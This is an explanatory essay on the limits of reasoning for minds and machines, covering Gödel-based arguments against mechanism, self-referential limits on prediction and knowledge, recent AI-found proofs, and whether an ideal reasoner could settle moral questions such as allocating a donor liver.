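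Turing anticipated part of this debate in 1950. He accepted that any particular machine has questions it can't answer correctly, but pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. We often give wrong answers ourselves. He added that outdoing one machine doesn't mean outdoing all of them, since another might be cleverer, such as one with an added consistency axiom.

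The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave another reply, using a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't make the rest of us better at reasoning than Lucas. Similarly, a machine's inability to prove its own G may not make it worse at reasoning than we are.

Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas's reasoning leaves open whether a person is a machine, but implies that a person who is one can't both know which machine they are and prove that it is consistent. Gödel had said much the same in 1951. He thought that if the mind were a machine unable to understand its own workings completely, it might mistake that inability for a lack of limits.

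Solomon Feferman thought that the choice between a machine and something beyond all machines was too narrow. He suggested that mathematicians may follow a few fixed but open-ended principles. One is induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. Mathematicians are ready to apply induction even to properties that nobody yet has the language to describe. There is nothing mysterious about this principle, but a formal system has a fixed vocabulary, so it doesn't capture such an open-ended commitment. A mechanist can still reply that some program might describe how people invent new vocabulary.

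### Penrose's two arguments

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989. He applied it to the methods of mathematicians in general instead of to one person. In *Shadows of the Mind* in 1994, he concluded that mathematicians don't use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. A sound algorithm never leads to a false statement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he also inferred that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics.

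The careful conclusion is plausible, but mathematicians could be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that nobody can know to be sound. Penrose thought both very unlikely. He doubted, for instance, that natural selection would have given our ancestors an unknowable algorithm for advanced mathematics, since advanced mathematics was no use to them.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, which tries to do without the premise that I can tell whether a given system is consistent:

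1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that I am the machine F.
2. I know that my mathematical reasoning is sound. So on this supposition F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F".
3. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and I have just worked this out from the supposition that I am F.
4. But if I am F, then whatever I can work out from that supposition is something F′ can prove, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
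5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers argued in 1995 that the fault in Penrose's argument is the assumption that I know I am sound, which leads to a contradiction even if no machine is involved. If I proved the sentence "I can never prove this sentence," it would be false. I know that I prove only truths, so I can never prove it. But this conclusion is the sentence itself, so I have just proved it. The contradiction in Penrose's argument therefore gives no particular reason to reject the supposition that I am F.

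Logicians can avoid the paradox by restricting how the words "true" and "prove" apply to sentences that contain them. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) examines Penrose's argument in a system called DTK, which allows such sentences but has rules that prevent the contradiction. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument fails. This matters because Gödel had hoped that solving these paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine.

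### Knowing that you are a machine without knowing which

William Reinhardt had already studied the older arguments in a simpler system in the 1980s. It combines the Peano axioms with rules for truth and rules for what the idealised mind can prove. Koellner calls it EAT and thinks that it grants Lucas and Penrose every assumption they make explicit. In this system, three claims that sound alike have different fates:

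- The mind is in fact some machine. Reinhardt proved that this is consistent with the rules.
- The mind can prove that it is some machine. Reinhardt conjectured that this is consistent too, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000.
- There is a particular machine that the mind can prove itself to be. Reinhardt showed that this leads to a contradiction.

An idealised mind could know that it runs some program without knowing which one, just as you can know that someone in a room is the oldest without knowing who it is. The results concern what the mind can *prove*. A brain scan might one day give someone excellent evidence that she runs a certain program, but she could not then also prove mathematically that everything the program outputs is true.

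Reinhardt's first result also explains why Lucas can't prove from these assumptions that the mind isn't a machine. The assumptions can all hold together when the mind is a machine.

The rules also can't imply that there are absolutely unsolvable problems. If we read "the mind can prove it" as simply "it is true", all of the rules still hold, because truths of logic are true, whatever follows from truths is true, and so on. But on this reading the mind can prove every truth. So each half of the disjunction is false in some situation that the rules allow, though no such situation makes both false. Koellner shows that neither half is provable in DTK either.

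Someone could still find a stronger principle about what minds can prove, and use it to establish one half of Gödel's disjunction. But people would need a reason to believe the principle, and the obvious candidates either assume the conclusion or lead to paradox. Koellner is sceptical about the terms of the whole debate, partly because he thinks the step from real people to a mind that knows every truth of logic is unjustified. If no facts about us determine what such a mind could prove, then the question of whether it is a machine may have no definite answer, like the question of how many grains make a heap.

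### A theorem about AI systems that people trust

A recent theorem applies the same reasoning to AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which appeared at the FORC conference on responsible computing in 2026, prove that no AI system can have all three properties in the title. They define them as follows:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
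- A group of people *trusts* a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The proof concerns an AI system A that judges whether programs always stop. It uses a program, which we can call `godel`, that takes as input the text of a program P and a record of everything A did while judging P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "P always stops", `godel` runs P on that same input and outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise `godel` stops at once.

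If A is accurate, `godel` always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly classified as stopping. But A can never output that `godel` always stops. If it did, someone could give `godel` its own text together with a record of A's output, and `godel` would then have to output something different from its own output. So an accurate A must answer "don't know", while people who trust A can work out in a few lines that `godel` always stops.

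The theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on each of its definitions. Its definition of trust, for example, lets the people in the proof assume that A is accurate without establishing it, and Panigrahy and Sharan allow that the assumption may rest on nothing more than testing. Strictly, then, these people can prove only that "if A is accurate, `godel` always stops", and Putnam would say that a machine can prove that as well. The system can't drop the "if", because a verdict from A that `godel` always stops would make that verdict false. People can drop it because `godel` doesn't depend on what they say. A second machine that trusted A could do the same, so the theorem separates a system from any outside observer, human or machine.

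The definition of human-level reasoning is also much stricter than its name suggests. A system that proved every theorem humans have ever proved, and cured every disease, would still fall short because of one program designed to make it fail. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is about the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

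Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version of the theorem for systems that are "calibrated" rather than perfectly accurate. In ordinary usage, a forecaster is calibrated if, over many cases, about 70 per cent of their 70 per cent predictions come true. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition applies to each program separately. Under it, a system that answers "it stops" six times out of ten about a program that does stop is not calibrated, although most people would call that a cautious guess in the right direction. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an AI system that is calibrated in the ordinary sense must fall behind people.

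Another of their results involves no undecidable problem. For any time limit, they describe a program that people who trust the system can easily show will run past the limit. An accurate system must answer "don't know" about this program unless it works for almost as long as the limit. A physically bounded machine would face such cases too, but they are again questions about what that machine itself will do.

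### Could undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

In 2025 the physicist Mir Faizal and three co-authors, including Lawrence Krauss, used Gödel's theorem to argue that our universe can't be a computer simulation. They reasoned that a complete theory of physics would be a formal system, so some truths about the universe would not be provable in it. They concluded that the universe must rest on something no algorithm can capture, and therefore can't be a simulation, since simulations run on algorithms. They cite Lucas and Penrose in support of the idea that truth can be grasped non-algorithmically.

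Critics objected that this confuses running a system with proving things about it. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. No program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the cells will eventually all die out. But any phone can run the game, because each step takes only a little counting. The unprovable truths are about what happens over an unlimited future, and a computer doesn't need them to compute the next step. For the same reason, inhabitants of a simulated universe could discover Gödel's theorem for themselves.

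Faizal and his co-authors also cite undecidable questions in physics, but these concern infinitely large systems. Similarly, the trouble with Shiraishi's particles arises only when we ask about grids of every size at once. To rule out a simulation, physicists would need to find a process in our universe that produces, in a finite time, a result no program could reproduce even approximately. A working computer orbiting the right kind of black hole would be one, but nobody has found anything like that.

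### The AI proofs of 2026

Gödel's theorem does not imply that machines lack the insight that deep mathematics requires, though many people thought it did. A slow search through every possible proof will eventually find deep proofs as well as shallow ones. But nobody knew whether a machine could find deep proofs in a reasonable time.

That question now has an answer. Levent Alpöge worked with Claude for months on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, and that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the proof's release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is therefore true, even if mathematicians will take much longer to understand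 why.

Other results needed far less human help than that proof, for which Alpöge could be given most of the credit. In October OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Most came from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average computing time at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, so the model was mostly doing more than searching for a number or shape that disproved a conjecture. According to Leech and colleagues, the proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest in all of mathematics. djbinder describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

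These results also weaken Penrose's case against an unknowable algorithm. He doubted that natural selection, which did not select for advanced mathematics, could produce a mathematical ability whose algorithm nobody can identify or prove sound. Training an AI model does something close to this. It adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and the resulting model can find deep proofs by methods that its makers can't fully describe and know to be fallible. Training is not natural selection, and the models learned from a great deal of human mathematics, but they show that a mind can be good at mathematics while following an algorithm that nobody knows to be sound.

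In *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough*, Jutla and Sharma (2026) draw a different lesson from undecidability. They argue that blind deduction can't discover much mathematics because the search is too large, so people borrow patterns from nature. For example, Joseph Fourier was studying the flow of heat when he claimed that waves could add up to almost any curve. They think an AI needs a vast store of such patterns too. The autumn's results fit this reasonably well, since the models that produced them had learned from an enormous amount of text and were not listing proofs in order. But Jutla and Sharma go too far when they say that patterns from nature get around the undecidability barrier. A good pattern can help a mind find a proof much sooner, but it can't supply one where none exists, and the halting problem applies to programs that match patterns as it does to any other program.

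None of this shows which half of Gödel's disjunction is true. Every proof that Lean has checked is a proof in Lean's formal system, and proving more theorems in that system doesn't show whether a human mind could go beyond it, or beyond every other system. Solving famous problems also doesn't show that all problems are solvable, since a problem that no acceptable proof could settle would still be open.

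No record of human proofs, however long, could show that the mind surpasses every machine, because all the theorems humans ever prove will make up a finite list, and some program prints exactly that list. If machines go on to prove everything that people can prove and much more, a defender of Lucas can always say that an idealised mind would eventually have proved something those machines can't. People who expected to see human superiority in the mathematics itself have lost their evidence, but Gödel's disjunction concerns what a mind could do with unlimited time, which nobody will ever observe.

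## Questions about the answerer itself

A program that judges other programs fails on `contrary` because `contrary` does the opposite of the verdict. A similar problem can arise outside mathematics, because any physical machine is part of the world it describes. Some truths would stop being true if the machine learned them, and some events depend on what the machine predicts.

### Truths that nobody could know

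The *knowability thesis* is that each truth could be known by someone at some time. In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that, if the thesis is true, each truth is in fact known by someone at some time, even though the thesis seems to allow for truths that nobody ever learns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), he got the proof from an anonymous referee in 1945, and nobody discovered until 2005 that the referee was the logician Alonzo Church.

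Suppose a certain oak had an even number of leaves at noon on 1 June 1700, and nobody ever finds out. Let *p* be "the oak had an even number of leaves". K means "someone at some time knows that", ◇ means "it is possible that", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

1. *p* ∧ ¬K*p*. The number was even, and nobody ever knows it.
2. If every truth is knowable, someone could know line 1: ◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*).
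3. Suppose someone does know it: K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*).
4. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them, so K*p* and K¬K*p*.
5. People can know only what is true, so K¬K*p* gives ¬K*p*.
6. Lines 4 and 5 give K*p* ∧ ¬K*p*, a contradiction, so line 3 is false.
7. Steps 3 to 6 used only logic and the meaning of "know", so line 3 is false in every possible situation: ¬◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*). This contradicts line 2.

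So if there is a truth that nobody ever knows, there is another that nobody *could* know. Equivalently, if every truth could be known, then each truth is known by somebody at some time. Hardly anyone believes that every truth gets known.

Someone could have counted the leaves in 1700, so their number need not be unknowable, but counting them would have made "nobody ever knows *p*" false. We have good reason to think that either "the number is even, and nobody ever knows it" or "the number is odd, and nobody ever knows it" is true, but we can't find out which.

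Fitch's proof rules out a world where people and machines miss some truths but could have known any of them. It doesn't rule out a mind that knows every truth, because in a world with such a mind there would be no unknown truth to put in line 1. Physically bounded machines have limited memory and will surely miss some truths, so there are truths that none of them could know. This ignorance is strange, though. Suppose we ask a machine whether it is true that the number was even and nobody ever knows it. If the machine has evidence that the number was even, it can correctly answer "no", because its own discovery has made "no" the right answer.

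### Replies to Fitch

The proof is a serious problem for philosophers such as Michael Dummett, who held that truth is just what someone could in principle verify. Williamson suggested in 1982 that they could avoid its conclusion by adopting *intuitionistic logic*, which does not allow the step from "it is not the case that *q* is false" to "*q* is true". Fitch's argument then shows only that if *p* is true, it is not the case that nobody ever knows it.

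This reply has a consequence that is hard to accept. It still follows that if nobody ever knows that the number of leaves was even, then it was not even. By the same reasoning, if nobody ever knows that it was not even, then it is false that it was not even. So if nobody ever knows either way, there is a contradiction. Intuitionists can consistently accept that not every question gets settled, but they can't accept that this one never will be, even though nobody counted the leaves and the tree rotted long ago.

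The philosopher Neil Tennant instead restricts the thesis to truths for which no contradiction follows from someone's knowing them. This excludes Fitch's example. Critics object that the only reason for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant replies that the interesting dispute was always about whether some other truths are unknowable because of their subject matter. He seems right. Someone who doubts that an unlimited mind could count the leaves of a vanished tree is worried about lost evidence, which Fitch's proof doesn't address.

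Dorothy Edgington, another philosopher, proposed that someone in a different possible situation could know the truths that nobody knows in ours. If a gardener had counted the leaves, she could have known that in *our* situation the number was even and nobody ever found out. Williamson objects that it is hard to see how the gardener could think about our situation in particular. Her word "actual" refers to her own situation, and nothing in ours affects her. Edgington answers that the gardener's world might share its history with ours up to the moment she starts counting.

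Chalmers picks out our world more neatly, by describing it completely. If D is the full description, a reasoner in another world can know that *if* D is true, the number was even and nobody ever knew it. Fitch's proof is no objection, because the reasoner doesn't claim to know that D is true.

But this does not help a machine inside the world. It could know the same conditional, but it would also have to know D to draw the conclusion. As Chalmers points out, if nobody in our history ever believes D, then D describes a world in which nobody believes D. If a machine came to believe D, it would be in a different world, where D is false.

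### A device that presses the other button

Laplace's intelligence only watches the world. Suppose instead that a machine must display a prediction at noon of which button, "left" or "right", a device will press a minute later. The device reads the display and presses the other button. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) points out that it is easy to show such devices are physically possible, and considers what would happen if a Laplacean intelligence had to reveal its prediction to one.

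The device presses the right button if the display reads "left" and the left button if it reads "right", so the prediction is wrong either way. Neither better data nor a halting oracle can change that.

The outcome may still be predictable. Suppose the machine displays "left" whenever it can't find a correct answer. An engineer who knows this can predict that the device will press the right button. The machine can also predict this correctly if it keeps the prediction somewhere the device can't read, even though the prediction it announces must fail. The machine and its owner could even agree on a code in which "left" means right, because the device responds only to the word on the display.

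Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, rejects the view that such cases make a deterministic universe fundamentally unpredictable. Some philosophers have used that view to argue that determinism leaves room for free will. The private prediction supports his position, because the device is easy to predict when it isn't connected to the display.

### People who learn the prediction

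A private prediction can also fail if the person it is about can work it out. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines someone who wants to prove a predictor wrong, has all the predictor's data about her, and can calculate whatever follows from them. She works out the prediction and does something else. Scriven concludes that the data must imply either a false prediction or none at all. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he writes. He also infers that God can know what we will do only by hiding this knowledge from us or taking away our ability to defy predictions.

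The conclusion about the data is too strong. If the world is deterministic, complete data about both the predictor and the person imply what she will do, and an observer whose reasoning she can't copy could work it out. Scriven replies that she could defy this observer too if she had the observer's data. That is true, but another observer whose reasoning she can't copy could then predict what she will do.

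In 1966, David Lewis and Jane Richardson found another weakness in Scriven's argument, which assumes that the predictor and the person both have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the person will do, which depends on her calculation of the prediction, which depends in turn on the predictor's own calculation. If they try to follow each other's reasoning in full, neither may ever finish. If they have to stop somewhere, the faster one has the advantage. So the argument offers people little protection from a far more capable machine, because they couldn't reproduce its calculations. They could do better by tossing a coin, which Scriven also recommends.

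Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine can fully predict its own future. A complete forecast would have to cover the work of making the forecast, which isn't over until the forecast is finished. *The Open Universe*, a London Review of Books piece on a later book by Popper, calls this point reasonable. The point applies only to complete forecasts, so a machine can still easily predict that it will switch itself off at midnight.

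MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, considers a scientist who writes an exact description of a woman's brain and shows it to her. If it describes the part that controls her breathing, reading it may excite her and change how fast she breathes. But the scientist can allow for this and find a description that will be correct once she has read it.

The economist Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that pollsters can sometimes do the same. Suppose a candidate would get 62 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and loses half a point for every point the published forecast is above 50. If the forecast is 62, she loses six points and gets 56, so the forecast is wrong. If it is 58, she loses four points and gets 58, so it is right. Scriven points out that this method can fail if voters react to who is ahead. Suppose 15 per cent of the electorate desert the candidate as soon as a forecast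 puts her above 50. Then no published figure can be correct, because any forecast above 50 leaves her with 47 and any other forecast leaves her with 62.

MacKay thinks the scientist faces a similar problem with the part of the person's brain that would store the description. If the person believes the description, that part changes and the description is out of date. He concludes that the description is not "the truth", even if it is accurate while the scientist keeps it secret, because the truth is what anyone would be right to believe. But "Anna is asleep" can be true even though Anna can't correctly believe it while she is asleep. It is simpler to accept that a person can't correctly believe some truths about herself, though others can.

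### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves limits that apply even if nobody is trying to defy a prediction. He starts with every complete history of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* has a setup, which includes its data, program and the question, and a conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". The device is part of the universe, so each history fixes both its setup and conclusion.

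Suppose we want to know what the sky will be like at noon. The device can *infer* the state of the sky if, for each possible state, some setup guarantees a correct conclusion about whether the sky will be in that state. The conclusion must be correct in every possible history with that setup. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later account of the theory, also uses this example.

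Wolpert's first result is that for every device there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it can't infer. The proof uses the question "Is this device's conclusion 'no'?" If the device concludes "yes", the right answer is "no", and vice versa. The result assumes nothing about the laws of physics, so it doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. It holds even if the device is an oracle machine, gives its conclusion after the event, or starts with the correct answer in its program.

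The question can also appear unrelated to the device. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and consider every state it could be in at noon today with "yes" on the device's display. Let H be the set of states that these will become by noon tomorrow under the laws of physics. Now ask the device whether the universe will be in a state outside H at noon tomorrow. The right answer is "yes" exactly when the display does not read "yes" at noon today, so the device always gets it wrong.

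Wolpert says that Laplace was therefore wrong "in a limited sense", even about a clockwork universe. The sense is very limited, because the question about H is really a question about the display, and Laplace didn't require his intelligence to display anything. Wolpert's result also doesn't rule out a second device that answers the question correctly.

His theorem about pairs of devices is more interesting. It assumes that they are independent, so that any setup of one is possible alongside any setup of the other. Two such devices can't both infer each other's conclusions:

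1. If A can infer B's conclusion, some setup of A guarantees a correct answer to "Is B's conclusion 'yes'?" With that setup, A's conclusion always matches B's.
2. If B can infer A's conclusion, some setup of B guarantees a correct answer to "Is A's conclusion 'no'?" With that setup, B's conclusion is always the opposite of A's.
3. Because A and B are independent, some possible history contains both setups. In that history their conclusions would have to be both the same and different.

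Wolpert also defines *strong* inference, in which one device can choose any setup for another and reliably infer the other's resulting conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not independent, so a universe can contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that one machine will always be right about another, but it could still be right nearly always. Wolpert accepts that the theorems often don't matter in practice, because we usually want answers to particular questions. For any question with at least two possible answers, his definitions allow some device that infers the answer, though this doesn't mean anyone could build it.

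### "This machine will never assert this sentence"

The sentence "This machine will never assert this sentence" works much like Whiteley's sentence about Lucas. A machine that asserts only truths will never assert it, so the sentence is true, and anyone else can assert it. The machine can still know that the sentence is true without asserting it.

If we change "assert" to "know", the machine can no longer avoid the problem by staying silent. If the machine knew the new sentence, the sentence would be false, and no one can know something false. So the sentence is true, and anyone else can know that it is. But if the machine follows the same reasoning, it seems to know the sentence too. This is the kind of contradiction Chalmers found in Penrose's argument.

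Another machine can't help with "Nobody ever knows this sentence", because "nobody" covers every machine. If somebody knew the sentence, it would be true, and so nobody would know it. That is a contradiction, so nobody knows it. But we have just proved the sentence, so apparently we do know it. Unlike most philosophers, JC Beall takes this paradox as evidence that a full description of human knowledge would contain a real contradiction. He thinks this would also weaken Fitch's proof.

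Chalmers's own theory has a similar problem with "This sentence is not scrutable from D". He thinks we should treat it like the ancient liar paradox, "This sentence is false", and that the most obvious treatment is to call such sentences indeterminate. If so, they are no objection to the claim that an unlimited mind could answer every question with a determinate answer. But philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the liar, so some of these sentences may still have determinate answers.

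### How much a second machine helps

A second machine can predict the button device if the device doesn't react to its prediction. If the device reads both displays and is set to make both wrong, one machine will still be right if they display different answers, since the device has only two buttons. Scriven generalizes this to say that someone with *n* options can defeat at most *n* − 1 predictors. But the displays still don't reveal which button the device will press, because they don't show which prediction is right.

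The answers to most questions people want answered, such as what causes a disease or whether a bridge will hold, don't depend on what a machine announces. The exceptions become more common as more people listen to the machine. A machine that nobody has heard of can predict a run on a bank from the bank's accounts and the mood of its customers. But if every customer trusts the machine, a public forecast of a run will cause one, and a forecast of calm will prevent one. Either forecast would be correct, so the machine can't use the data to decide which one to publish.

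## Whether reasoning can settle questions of value

If a machine's forecast could either calm a bank's customers or start a run, the machine has to choose, and most people would say that calm is better. In harder cases people disagree about what is better, and many hope a very intelligent machine could tell us. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence could answer ethical questions more accurately than humans "in so far as they have correct answers" that reasoning and evidence can reach. This is almost certainly true, since a superintelligence would reason and weigh evidence better than we do, but it is much less certain how many ethical questions have such answers.

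Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who will die this week without it. Grace is 61 and has waited three years for a transplant. Tom is 25 and joined the waiting list last month. Who should get the liver?

### What the machine could settle

People who argue about such cases are often arguing about facts. A machine with good medical data could estimate much more accurately than any surgeon how long each patient would live with the new liver. Say the answer is 12 years for Grace and 40 for Tom. The machine could also estimate other effects, such as whether older people would stop registering as donors if hospitals favoured the young. It might even find a way to divide the liver and save both patients, as surgeons sometimes do for an adult and a child. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be able to eliminate disease and poverty, and many moral dilemmas would disappear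 with them.

The machine could also check whether our principles are consistent. Perhaps the hospital's committee believes both that organs should go where they add the most years of life and that whoever has waited longest should go first. The machine could point out that these principles conflict here, and that the committee followed one of them last year and the other the year before.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that reason could do little more than this. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that it can influence what we do in only two ways, by showing that something we would care about exists or by showing how to get what we want. Someone who sees a fruit in the distance may wrongly expect it to be delicious and then choose a bad way of reaching it. Hume found no other kind of mistake that reason could correct.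 If he was right, the machine can establish the facts and point out the conflict, but it can't discover whether Tom's 28 extra years matter more than Grace's long wait.

### From "is" to "ought"

Hume complained that every writer on morality he had read moved suddenly from claims about what *is* so to claims about what *ought* to be so, without explaining how one could follow from the other. Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that scholars disagree about what Hume meant. On the usual reading, he was making a point about logic. No list of facts about Grace and Tom implies that Tom ought to get the liver, unless we add a premise such as "a scarce organ ought to go where it adds the most years". There are trivial exceptions (for example, "Tom is 25" implies "either Tom is 25 or Grace ought to get the liver"), but they don't help anyone choose who should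 get the liver.

The gap alone doesn't stop an unlimited mind from answering moral questions. A list of particle positions also doesn't logically imply that there is a kangaroo in the room without a premise about what kangaroos are, but Chalmers's ideal reasoner can supply that premise. The reasoner would have to justify the moral premise too, and Hume argued that reason can't do this. He asked readers to examine a wilful murder from every side, and said they would find motives, thoughts and actions, but not the wrongness, until they looked inside themselves and found a feeling of disapproval. He added that nobody blames a sapling that grows up and kills its parent oak, even though it stands in the same relation to its parent as a man who murders his father.

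Hume expected the reply that a tree has no will, and answered that the murderer's will only causes the relation and doesn't change it. This answer is unconvincing because a murderer knows whom he is killing and a sapling doesn't, which is a factual difference. The murder example is better, though it assumes that if wrongness were there, we would recognise it as one more item in the scene.

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that no definition could close the gap. Suppose someone defines "good" as "what we desire to desire". We can still meaningfully ask whether it is good to desire to desire a particular thing. Similarly, if we accept that Tom would gain the most years, it is still worth asking whether he ought to get the liver, but not whether he would gain the most years. Moore concluded that "good" stands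 for a simple, indefinable property.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes the objection that Moore's test may rule out too much. A definition that captures everything in a concept looks like a tautology, so any informative definition will leave a question that feels open. Another objection is that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Moore's argument therefore shows at most that "good" and "what adds the most years" are different concepts. They could still refer to the same thing, and a machine might be able to find that out.

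### If there are moral truths to discover

*Moral realists* believe that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Some, such as Richard Boyd, think moral words work like "water". People used "water" to refer to H₂O long before they knew any chemistry, and they may likewise have used "good" to refer to some natural property that guided their use of the word. This view explains how whole societies could have been wrong about slavery and later learned better. A machine with a full record of how people talk and live could identify the property and work out which patient it favours.

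The difficulty for Boyd's theory is that another community's moral words might refer to a different property. Perhaps our "ought" refers to something that favours Tom, and the neighbouring country's to something that favours Grace. Both countries can then be right, because they are talking about different things. But if a surgeon from each country were deciding who should get the same liver, they would certainly seem to be disagreeing.

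Other realists think that we learn basic moral truths by reflection, much as we learn that an axiom is true. The London Review of Books' *On What Matters* reports that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought moral knowledge must ultimately rest on intuition. He also thought that our intuitions, once we make them coherent, support utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most happiness. Utilitarianism would probably favour Tom, but many people who have reflected just as carefully reject it.

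Derek Parfit's best-known example in favour of reflection is about prudence. A man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays, so he chooses agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He has made no mistake of fact or logic, but almost everyone thinks he is making a mistake. If they are right, Hume was wrong and reason can criticise what we want. Sharon Street, who rejects realism, replied that we need to be careful about what we are imagining. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which disputes her reply, she pointed out that if the man starts to care at the stroke of midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict, with one plotting to make sure the other suffers. That might explain some of our sense that something is wrong, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.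 Even if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, people agree about this man far more than they agree about livers.

Street has also argued that natural selection gave us many of our basic values, such as caring for our children, because they helped our ancestors reproduce. If moral truths are independent of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched them. Realists answer that every inquiry must start from some beliefs, and we can't check all of them independently. This is a fair defence of our moral beliefs, but it also means that an unlimited mind would need the right starting points as well as perfect reasoning. If it started with badly mistaken intuitions, it might become perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

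### If there is nothing to discover, or the answer depends on us

*Expressivists* such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard think that someone who says "Tom ought to get the liver" is expressing an attitude or a plan, roughly "give it to Tom", rather than describing anything. This view explains why two people can agree on every fact about Grace and Tom and still disagree about what ought to happen, and why moral opinions usually move people to act. It also explains Moore's open question, because no description of the patients amounts to a plan.

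The main difficulty for expressivists is with sentences that contain a moral claim without asserting it. A nurse can believe that if Tom ought to get the liver, the hospital ought to phone him tonight, without being for or against his getting it. Expressivists have offered several accounts of such sentences, but none is generally accepted.

Expressivists can still call moral claims true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* explains, they can adopt a theory on which calling a moral belief "true" doesn't imply that it represents a moral reality. "It's true that Tom ought to get the liver" then adds nothing to "Tom ought to get the liver". A machine that announced the true answer would therefore be taking a side rather than reporting a discovery. J. L. Mackie, by contrast, thought that moral claims are attempts to describe special facts, but that there are no such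 facts. If he was right, the machine should correct the committee's question, as it should correct Kepler's question about the six planets.

*Constructivists* think that moral truths exist but depend on the people who value things. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defends a version of this view based on what she calls the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values some things. On her account, a person ought to do whatever follows from their own values once those values are consistent and the person has the facts right. Someone who most deeply values people taking turns ought to favour Grace, while someone who cares most about saving years of life ought to favour Tom. A machine that knew each person well enough could work out both answers and show people when they are wrong about what their own values imply.

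Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, thinks that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, so everyone's reasoning leads to some of the same duties. Street denies that merely valuing something commits us to very much. She therefore accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above all else would have reason to torture people. Many philosophers consider this a good reason to reject her view. Real people's values also often conflict, and there may be several equally good ways of making them consistent. If some of these ways favour Grace and others favour Tom, there may be no answer for the machine to find.

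### Chalmers's attempt to cover every case

Chalmers tried to show that moral truths are scrutable without deciding which of these theories is right. Hunt (2020), in *Unscrutable Morality*, sets out his reasoning:

- If there are no moral truths, the ideal reasoner has nothing to work out.
- If moral claims are true relative to a speaker's or a society's standards, the reasoner can work them out from the truths about those standards.
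- If moral properties are natural properties, the reasoner can find out which ones guide our moral responses.
- If we learn moral truths through our emotions, the reasoner needs "a big heart as well as a big brain".

That leaves the view that some moral truths are unknowable even to someone who knows every non-moral truth and reflects perfectly. Chalmers finds this view unattractive because he thinks the best reason to be a moral realist is that we seem to know some moral truths. But Brian Garrett points out in a review of Chalmers that a realist could think we derive moral truths from other moral truths, and never from non-moral ones alone. Chalmers could add moral principles to the base, or appeal to truths that reasoning reveals even though they aren't true by definition. He suspects that ethics contains some.

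All this protects the scrutability thesis, but it may not help the committee. If there are no moral truths, the thesis is trivially true of ethics, and the committee still has to decide what to do with the liver.

Hunt objects that Chalmers set out to derive moral truths from PQTI, his base of mainly physical and experiential truths, but ended up deriving them from *all* non-moral truths. These include truths about societies and about what people mean and intend, which Chalmers has to derive from PQTI separately. Hunt also objects that the argument is circular if each derivation assumes that the others succeed. This is a gap in Chalmers's argument, but it doesn't show that any moral truth is beyond the unlimited mind, because we could give that mind the truths about societies as well.

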